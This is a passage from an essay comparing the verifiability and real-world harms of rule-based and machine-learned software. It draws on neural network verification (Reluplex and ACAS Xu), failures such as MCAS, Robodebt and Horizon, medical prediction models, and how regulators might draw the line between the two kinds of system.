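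Each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as a major obstacle to using general-purpose solvers on networks.

A cleverer method can skip most of the cases for some networks, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, which use units called ReLUs. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

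The reason is that ReLUs can do logic. If *a* and *b* are each either 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the logical "or", and 1 − *a* is "not". With enough of these pieces, someone could build a network that evaluates any logical formula. A fast way to answer every question about networks would then also reveal whether any given formula can come out true, and computer scientists have looked for a fast general solution to that problem for over half a century.

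Hand-written rules have this difficulty too, since a set of rules made of "and", "or" and "not" poses the same logical problem directly. Programs with unrestricted loops are worse in theory, because no method can decide for every such program whether it will ever stop. But these results concern the hardest cases, and programmers usually write code that is much easier to verify. They divide it into small functions with separate purposes, whereas training doesn't divide a network this way. An engineer verifying the code can prove something about one function and use that result to prove something about the next.

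Katz and colleagues designed their tool, Reluplex, to put off splitting the problem into cases as long as possible. It starts with trial values for all the units and allows some to be inconsistent, for instance when a unit's sum is −2 but its output is recorded as 3. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into a case where a unit is active and a case where it is inactive only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

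### The collision-avoidance table and its networks

The researchers tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid others. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which was developed to improve on the collision-warning systems airliners already carry. Engineers described the problem mathematically, including the aim of avoiding collisions without raising needless alarms, and an optimisation program, rather than a person, calculated the best advice for each situation.

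The result was a lookup table of more than 2 GB, large enough to be a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. The networks are learned systems, trained on the table. The table is harder to classify, because people wrote the method but a computer calculated the entries without fitting anything to past records.

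Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The lowest score wins. These are some of the requirements that Katz and colleagues checked:

| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" always scores below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
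| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | 42 | proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer in time |
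| If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so even its positive results fall slightly short of a full guarantee, as its developers acknowledge.

The researchers later decided that the counterexamples for the 35 networks in the second row showed acceptable behaviour. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which the requirement hadn't allowed for. In the last row, the network's output really did differ from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

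The table would have been easier to check against any of these requirements, although it uses about 700 times as much memory. A short program could read every entry for aircraft directly ahead and report any that gave "clear of conflict". Each entry covers one situation, so engineers can correct it without changing the others, whereas changing one weight in a network can affect the advice in many situations. The network's inputs also vary continuously, so a wrong answer could lie between any two tested points. For this reason, Katz and colleagues considered the 1.5 million simulated encounters that developers of the ACAS X family had run insufficient for the networks.

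Checking the table's entries still doesn't show that the advice prevents collisions, which is the most important requirement. That takes a separate and difficult proof, in which someone has to work out how both aircraft will move after each piece of advice. In a 2015 study cited by Katz and colleagues, Jeannin and others did this for an ACAS X table to find the situations in which following its advice is safe. They also found some cases where the table's advice conflicted with the safety conditions.

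The networks' developers could at least compare them with the table, much as Collins could compare its cruise-altitude network with the original algorithm. Compression loses some information, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes a remedy called Safety Net, which combines the networks with other stored data so that the compressed version still gives the correct results while using less memory than the original. This works because the engineers know the correct result for every entry. Katz and colleagues report that where a network and the table disagree, the network is sometimes better, because its advice changes smoothly while the table's jumps from one entry to the next.

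Verification tools are much better than they were in 2017. The ACAS Xu networks are a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, and the best entrants now take seconds or minutes to solve problems that took Reluplex hours. Some can also check image classifiers with millions of weights, though they usually show only that small changes to a particular picture don't change the answer. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a type often used for images.

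### Small models and large rule books

The ACAS table shows that a very large program can be easy to check if its parts don't interact. The bank's scorecard is easy to check for the same reason. Suppose the bank requires that lower card debt never reduces an applicant's score. A reader can see that the scorecard meets this requirement, because its points for card debt rise from −13 to −3 to +8 as debt falls. Nothing else in the application can change this, because the score is the sum of the points.

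The reader can also find the lowest possible score by adding up the points for the worst band of each of the 16 characteristics. If each had four bands, there would be about 4.3 billion combinations, but the reader would need to check at most 64 numbers. Although the scorecard is a learned system, one person could verify it against any requirement of this kind in an afternoon.

The ensemble of 10,000 trees is much harder to verify because the trees interact. The effect of card debt can depend on the rest of the record, so a tool has to search through combinations of characteristics. A single small tree fitted to the same data would be easy to check, because someone could read every path from top to bottom.

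Rules that people wrote can interact just as badly as the parts of a learned system. XCON's 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs and 40 billion groups of three. Most of those groups probably never matter, but an engineer who wants to prove something about the whole system has to establish which ones do. The maintainers also changed the rules often, and each change could have invalidated earlier proofs. AI that can write proofs quickly would help a lot with this, since it can redo the work overnight, but it would help less with deciding what the rules were supposed to achieve together.

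The requirements for the French income tax program are in the tax code, which legislators wrote in ordinary language. Before anyone can prove that the program is correct, someone has to translate the law into mathematics, settle its ambiguities and get lawyers to agree with the result. Although the program is entirely hand-written, verifying it might take longer than verifying the ACAS Xu networks against their table.

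### "Recognise a pedestrian"

In all of these cases, someone could at least write the requirement down, but nobody can do that for many of the jobs that companies give to machine learning. To prove that a car's camera system recognises pedestrians correctly, for example, engineers would need a formula that separates every picture with a pedestrian from every picture without one. People recognise pedestrians easily but can't express how they do it as conditions on the brightness of pixels. If someone did find such a formula, engineers could put it in the car and would hardly need a neural network.

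Developers of learned systems use examples to specify what they want. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a learned system's intended behaviour emerges from its training, whereas engineers of conventional systems write "shall" statements. A collection of 100,000 labelled photographs shows what the developers of a self-driving car want in 100,000 cases. If none of the photographs shows a person in a wheelchair under an umbrella, the collection does not specify what the car should do about one.

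Researchers can still prove weaker properties. The most common is *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same answer as long as no individual input value changes by more than a small set amount. Katz and colleagues checked this at five points for one ACAS Xu network. At one of them, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 would alter the advice, but found a change of up to 0.05 that did.

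A proof that a network will label every slightly altered version of a picture the same way can cover an enormous number of inputs. If each of the 10,000 pixels in a black-and-white picture can get one shade lighter, get one shade darker or stay the same, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, a number with nearly 4,800 digits. But they all look like the original, and if the network labels a pedestrian in the original as a lamp post, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake with the others.

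Engineers also can't require a detector to be robust to small changes in every image. If someone gradually turns a picture of a pedestrian into one of an empty road, a working detector has to change its answer at some point, and near that point a tiny difference in the image will change the result. Engineers would need the missing definition of a pedestrian to decide where that point should be.

Hand-written rules would have the same problem here as they do with runways. Programmers might define a pedestrian as an upright shape between 1 and 2 metres tall that moves at less than 3 metres a second. Even if they proved that the code follows this definition, the car would still miss a crawling toddler.

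Sometimes engineers can avoid the problem by changing the task. For example, they could require that a car never drives too fast to stop within the distance that its sensors report as clear, and they could prove that the speed controller meets this requirement. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. Nobody has to define a pedestrian, because a laser sensor can detect any solid object. However, the proof assumes that the sensor works, and the car will also brake for a drifting plastic bag. To avoid that, the software would have to distinguish bags from people, which again needs a requirement that nobody can write.

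### The technique or the task

Much of the apparent difference in how easily rule-based and learned systems can be verified comes from the tasks they are given. Companies often choose machine learning because they can't specify a task well enough to program it. Comparing the resulting system with flight-control code, whose requirements engineers have refined for decades, is therefore a poor basis for concluding that learned systems can't be verified. It would be fairer to compare learned systems with hand-written programs that do the same job. In detecting pedestrians, for example, neither has a complete requirement to meet, and the hand-written program would probably make more mistakes.

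Even when the task is the same, the technique affects how hard a system is to verify. Reluplex took hours to check a network of 300 units against requirements that a simple program could have checked against the table almost at once. Reviewers can also read well-organised code function by function and notice behaviour that nobody asked for, while a verification tool finds only violations of the requirements that someone thought to enter. Recent progress in AI-written proofs may widen this gap for a time, because Anthropic's project and Leip's both concern ordinary code. Such proofs can cover the loop that runs a neural network, but they don't explain what the weights do.

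For the same well-specified task, rule-based software is usually easier to verify if its developers kept it simple. This gives a regulator good reason to ask for different evidence about a large neural network, but it is a poor reason to ask for less evidence about a program merely because people wrote it. A regulator could instead ask developers how precisely they can state the requirement and how much of it they have checked on the finished program. By those measures, the ACAS Xu networks would do better than a hand-written pedestrian detector, and the 16-line scorecard would do better than XCON.

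## Whether rule-based systems do less harm

Rule-based software is easier to verify, but that makes it safer only if developers verify it and start from a sound requirement. In several of the best-documented software failures of the past 25 years, they did not do both. Courts, royal commissions and accident investigators have traced these failures in enough detail to tell whether the mistake was in the requirement, the code, the data, the installation or the law.

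### MCAS: a bad requirement

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was part of the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose large engines could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. When the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the tail to bring the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Engineers wrote all of this logic themselves rather than fitting a model to data.

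In October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. Five months later, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

The MCAS code met its requirements, which allowed it to rely on one of the aircraft's two sensors and to act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. During development, Boeing raised the largest tail movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than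 ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed. After their plane crashed, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software.

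MCAS is strong evidence against treating hand-written code as a sign of safety. It is less useful for deciding whether learned systems need extra rules, because aviation regulators already required a great deal of evidence for hand-written code. The fatal errors were in the assumptions about sensors and pilots, and a neural network built on the same assumptions would have been just as dangerous.

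### Robodebt and MiDAS: guilt by arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler logic. The Department of Human Services wanted to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, the department's system took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt.

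Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and received benefits for the other half. Her average over the year would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits, even if all her reports were correct. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme, points out that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

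Anyone could have checked the division in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the requirement was wrong, and so was the department's view of the law. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Information Age puts the number of people who received debt notices higher, at 526,000.

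By late 2016, the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Some concerned income from as far back as 2010–11, so people had to find old payslips to defend themselves. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says that the scheme continued until November 2019 despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight inquiries and many tribunal decisions against averaging failed to stop it. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the department kept using the formula for everyone else.

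Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, which it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS compared people's claims with employers' records, and could spread a worker's wages evenly over a quarter, as Robodebt had over a year. When the records differed, it sent the person a questionnaire. Failing to answer within ten days could lead to an automatic finding of fraud, and many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The agency could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times that amount.

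The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. Fully automated findings had continued until 2015, by which time recipients were already suing. Michigan had also bought fraud-detection software from SAS, an analytics company, so statistical models may have contributed to some of the flags. But people had chosen the rules that turned a missing answer into a finding of fraud.

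Both cases support technology-neutral regulation. The EU AI Act excludes human-written rules, so it would probably not cover Robodebt's formula, even though the formula affected hundreds of thousands of people. Laws on automated decisions require notice, reasons and an appeal, which would have helped in Michigan. In Australia, people could already appeal, but there was no check on the whole scheme before it started.

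Bank-style validation could have provided that check. Average income is an estimate of fortnightly income, and a reviewer could have compared it with the payslips of a few hundred people. This supports regulating programs according to whether they make uncertain estimates. But dividing by 26 is simple arithmetic, which the current US bank guidance excludes from its definition of a model.

### Horizon and Knight Capital: bad code and a missed server

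The UK Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches from 1999. Horizon recorded sales and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the cash fell short, the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to pay the difference. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

Some of the shortfalls came from faults in the code. In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland was moving £8,000 to another branch when her screen froze. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left her accounts £24,000 short. In 2019, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that about 1,000 people had been convicted based on Horizon's data and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves.

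The Post Office investigated and prosecuted the cases itself, and told some subpostmasters that nobody else had reported problems. Fujitsu, which ran the system, held technical records that might have cleared the subpostmasters. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A fault could therefore stay hidden for years, even though the code was entirely hand-written and engineers could read it.

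The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the trouble at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, to a software installation. Knight's software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, then moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

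In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code that reused the setting which had once switched on Power Peg, an old trading function. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter for filled shares no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

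An internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for stopping the software when it malfunctioned. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

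The remedy was ordinary. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. A coverage analysis under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, would have led reviewers to ask why Power Peg was still there.

Both cases support basic software controls for any consequential program, including the code that runs a learned model, since a technician can also forget to update a server that hosts a neural network. Neither case is clearly about automated decisions or models, however. Horizon produced a balance, and people made the accusations. Knight's software followed orders and made no forecasts, as far as the SEC describes it.

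### What went wrong with learned systems

The health software company Epic sells hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552) and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. By these figures, about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not already received timely antibiotics.

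The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so she learns little from an alert based on that order.

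This first model was a form of logistic regression, the same family of methods as the bank's scorecard. Its 2022 replacement is an ensemble of boosted trees. Wong and colleagues compared the two in four US health systems and found that the new one did better in all of them, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. A regulator who assumed that simpler learned models are safer would have favoured the older, worse model. More than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025.

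These studies measured accuracy and didn't count patients who came to harm. Most of the new model's alerts are also false. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a model that health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Its developers wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs but trained it to predict costs, which it did quite well. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the model gave Black patients lower scores.

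Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra help. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers could discover this only because they had the model's inputs and outputs, along with data on the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get all of this information.

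The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past childcare benefit applications to predict which new ones were likely to be wrong. Officials checked the applications with the highest risk scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator of risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

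Tens of thousands of families suffered in the wider scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, but the model was only one cause. A parliamentary inquiry described how officials treated groups of parents as fraudsters and demanded full repayment over small errors. A parent who couldn't document a few hundred euros of costs might have to return €10,000. People wrote that policy, and the courts upheld it for years. Nobody has established how many families would have avoided harm if officials had chosen cases at random.

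A fatal accident involving a self-driving car had a similar mixture of causes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

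Developers use learned models for tasks like recognising objects, but several of the other faults were choices about written logic. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out where she was going. Its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it recognised that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

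### Are any of these failures peculiar to learning?

Changed data may be the clearest reason for learned systems to do more harm than rule-based ones, because a learned model depends on new cases resembling the old ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that the first Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so in one of them it did worse than chance. Even with the new model, which each site had adjusted to its own records, Wong and colleagues needed an alert threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia to catch 60 per cent of cases at each site. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

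Both rule-based and learned systems can use a poor proxy for the true goal. Robodebt used average income in place of actual income, and a health official could easily have written a rule that offered extra care to last year's most expensive patients. But the mistake can be harder to see in a learned system. The developers of the cost model could point to its accurate predictions because they had trained it to predict costs, whereas the assumption behind Robodebt was visible in its formula.

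Errors that nobody can locate are also less specific to learned systems than they seem. Knight's engineers couldn't find their fault while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute, and subpostmasters couldn't find the faults in Horizon for years. Investigators with full access eventually traced both to particular pieces of code. An ensemble of trees may have no faulty tree to find, but Obermeyer and colleagues were still able to trace the bias they studied to a decision people had made about what to predict.

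The case for separate duties for learned systems is therefore strongest for the choice of what to predict, the training data, and testing in each new place of use. It doesn't cover every part of a law on automated decisions, because most of the protections that would have helped the Dutch parents would also have helped the people MiDAS accused.

### Hospital warning scores with and without AI

Famous failures are a poor basis for comparing techniques, because the systems did such different jobs. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six tools on the same job, using records of 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. Each tool estimates whether a patient on an ordinary ward is about to get much worse, which the researchers defined as dying on the ward or moving to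 intensive care within 24 hours. This happened in 4.6 per cent of stays.

Three of the tools are points tables. In one, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a nurse gives points for how far breathing rate, blood pressure and other signs are from normal, then adds them up. The other three are commercial products that the study classes as AI. The researchers set the alert thresholds so that most of the tools caught about half the cases, then measured how often an alert was right.

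| Tool | Type | AUC | Alerts followed by deterioration within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI (boosted trees) | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | points table | 0.831 | 8.7% |
| NEWS | points table | 0.829 | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 6.3% |
| MEWS | points table | 0.757 | 8.2% |

About one in six eCART alerts was correct, compared with one in eleven for NEWS and one in sixteen for the Epic index. The figure for MEWS makes it look better than it is, because its threshold caught only 44 per cent of cases. Over whole hospital stays, eCART flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS at this threshold and missed only 66 more who deteriorated.

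At a stricter threshold, eCART flagged 12,711 of the 16,693 patients who deteriorated, NEWS flagged 11,238, and the Epic index flagged 8,967. NEWS typically gave eight hours' warning, and the Epic index gave one hour. A hospital that replaced NEWS with the Epic index because it was AI would have had fewer alerts but missed 2,271 more patients.

The study doesn't show that hand-written rules do as well as learned ones in general. The best tool was learned, and the worst was MEWS, whose points doctors chose largely by judgement. NEWS is harder to classify because a committee of Britain's Royal College of Physicians set its points but started from a score that researchers had tuned on patient records, so part of its logic may count as learned.

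Performance also varied between hospitals for both kinds of tool. Across the seven hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.784 to 0.870 for NEWS and from 0.866 to 0.931 for eCART, so eCART's lowest AUC was nearly as high as NEWS's highest. A points table can therefore also perform worse when it is used at a different hospital.

There are reasons for caution about the ranking. Edelson and colleagues list AgileMD, the company that makes eCART, among their affiliations. They calculated the eCART and NEWS scores afterwards from stored records, while staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during treatment. If a nurse acts on a correct alert and prevents a crisis, the alert looks false in the data. This is a less likely explanation for the ranking, because the results were similar in hospitals with and without mobile alerts. In two of three earlier studies, which defined deterioration differently,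 the Epic index seemed to do better than NEWS.

Newer studies confirm that the products differ but don't repeat the comparison. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined seven studies of the Epic index and found an average AUC of 0.79, close to the Yale result. Wong and colleagues say the new sepsis model outperforms some simple clinical scores, but they base this on other studies and didn't run those scores on their own patients.

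These results fit best with regulating tools by whether they make uncertain predictions, as bank guidance tries to do. All six tools needed testing on real patients, and whether a tool was AI was a poor predictor of its results. A law that required such tests only for learned systems would exempt MEWS. If extra requirements led a hospital to choose NEWS over eCART, it would detect 1,473 fewer deteriorating patients at the stricter threshold, in a population like Yale's. Detecting those patients might not help them live longer, although Edelson and colleagues cite a study that linked an earlier version of eCART to fewer deaths.

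### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Recalls offer a broader view because US makers must report many of them to the FDA, whatever technology the device uses. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices, or 4.8 per cent, by August 2024. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 60 of 950, or 6.3 per cent. Many recalls correct a device without removing it from hospitals, and a recall doesn't mean that anyone was hurt.

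Devices are often recalled for faults outside their learned part. Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 2.1 per cent for standalone software and 12.1 per cent for software combined with hardware. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists recalls for weak batteries and a broken tilting mechanism. It attributes 75 per cent of the recalls to software, but these include faults that ordinary code can cause, such as losing scans or sending them to multiple patients.

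Lee and colleagues report that 43 per cent of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices that took the same regulatory route. This might mean that AI devices reach the market too early, but many of them are new. A device cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year, so the recalls seen so far will tend to be early ones. The comparison group also includes devices with no software.

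Only Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, compare AI devices directly with other devices that involve software. They looked at the causes that makers gave:

| Cause of recall | AI devices (162 recalls) | Software-related devices (9,639 recalls) |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% |
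| Device design | 8% | 15% |
| Faulty material or component | 1% | 8% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 6% |

Software design is the leading cause of recalls in both groups. Its larger share among AI devices is hard to interpret because many of them are pure software and can't have a faulty component. The share still under investigation might be because faults in learned systems are harder to locate, or because more of the recalls were recent.

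The table can't show which kind of device fails more often. Chen and colleagues found the software-related devices by searching recall records for the word "software", so that group includes only devices that had been recalled. Dividing recalls by devices gives about 3.1 per software-related device and 0.2 per AI device, but the gap comes from how the researchers built the groups.

The recall studies suggest that clinical testing matters. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 2.6 per cent of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 per cent of those without one. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after allowing for the type of company, the medical field and the period of clearance. Ren and colleagues' adjusted estimates are less certain, and the range of estimates for devices with missing study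 information includes no effect. If the link is real, it supports asking for clinical evidence for any device that informs treatment, including one with hand-written rules.

### Why incidents can't settle the question

Nobody can turn these failures into rates, because there is no common count of rule-based and learned systems in use. Suppose inquiries found ten disasters among 10,000 rule-based systems and three among 1,000 learned ones. The rule-based systems would have more disasters but a third of the failure rate. If there were 20,000 learned systems instead, the learned systems would have the lower rate. Even in medicine, where reporting is relatively good, *From model failure to system harm* (2026) finds no estimate of AI-related harm that accounts for how much people use the systems. It cites a study of 266 reports about machine-learning devices in which 16 per cent described actual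 harm, but that is a share of reports, so it doesn't show how often the devices hurt patients.

The famous cases also tend to be those where the harm was obvious. A plane crash or a thousand convictions will lead to an inquiry, but a model that ranks some patients slightly too low may never produce an event that anyone notices. This could make learned systems look safer than they are. Publicity about AI could have the opposite effect by drawing researchers and journalists to learned systems while payroll programs go unexamined. Collections of AI incidents don't correct for these biases, since their editors have to decide what counts as an AI incident. The AI Incident Database lists the MCAS crashes among its first entries, although MCAS contained no machine learning.

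Past failures are also hard to compare because the systems differ in age. Horizon had been in use for about 20 years before the High Court ruled on its faults. Most learned systems that make decisions about people are much younger, so some of their failures have probably not come to light yet. Older programs have also had more years to go wrong, so a longer list of past disasters doesn't show that they are more dangerous in any given year.

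Many systems contain both written rules and learned models, and the harm they do can have more than one cause. The Tempe accident was partly due to a written rule that imposed a one-second delay, not just to machine learning. In the Dutch scandal, the repayment policy also contributed to the harm, along with the algorithm.

To produce better evidence, authorities would have to record failures and systems in use in the same way for both kinds of software. Canada's published impact assessments, which cover both kinds, are a start. The EU's database of high-risk systems will contain only those that count as AI, so researchers won't be able to use it to check whether the hand-written programs outside the AI Act do less harm.

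## Whether a workable line can be drawn

Authorities have to be able to tell rule-based systems from learned ones to regulate them separately or count their failures separately. They can't always do this by looking at the finished program.

### Two lenders with the same code

Suppose Alder Bank and Birch Bank both refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their yearly income, using the same line of code. A credit committee chose the limit at Alder, while a learning algorithm chose it at Birch from the records of 1,000 past borrowers, 100 of whom had defaulted.

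Birch's algorithm tried every whole percentage from 1 to 99 and kept the cut-off that best separated defaulters from everyone else. One common way to measure this is entropy, which is zero when everyone in a group has the same outcome and highest when half of them default. If a share *p* of a group defaults, its entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A cut-off's score is the entropy of all the borrowers minus the average entropy of the two groups it creates, weighted by size. At 40 per cent, 800 borrowers are below the cut-off and 5 per cent of them defaulted, while 200 are above it and 30 per cent of them defaulted. The score is 0.469 − (0.8 × 0.286 + 0.2 × 0.881), or about 0.064. At 30 per cent, 600 borrowers are below the cut-off and 4 per cent of them defaulted, while 400 are above it and 19 per cent of them defaulted. The score is about 0.043, so the algorithm selects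 40 per cent over 30.

The purpose of the two programs isn't in doubt under the EU AI Act. The law firm William Fry notes that draft guidelines from 2026 treat AI systems that score applicants for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk. What matters is whether the programs are AI systems. Alder's probably isn't, because people defined its only rule. For Birch's, it helps to look at how much the data determined. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, proposes a scale:

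| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | a hand-written rule |
| 1 | the numbers in a fixed formula | logistic regression |
| 2 | a choice among options that people listed | automatic selection of which characteristics to use |
| 3 | the structure of the logic | a decision tree |
| 4 | the features that the logic uses | a deep neural network |

Poretschkin concludes that the Act excludes level 0 and covers levels 3 and 4, but that the law is unclear about levels 1 and 2. Birch used the method that builds decision trees, which normally puts a program at level 3. But a single cut-off at a whole percentage has only 99 possible values, which someone could list in advance. Two cut-offs allow 4,851 combinations and five allow about 71.5 million, so with more cut-offs the structure effectively comes from the data. Poretschkin excludes programs with only one or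 two cut-offs from level 3. Birch's program is therefore probably at level 2, where the law is unclear.

The result is different under the US bank guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), because both rules may well fall outside it. The guidance excludes deterministic rules with no theory behind them, which covers Alder's rule if the committee simply guessed. Birch's rule rests on statistics, so that exclusion doesn't apply, but a single comparison is hardly a "complex quantitative method". The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) suggests that the guidance's new definition may also leave out k-means clustering, a learning method that banks use to group similar customers.

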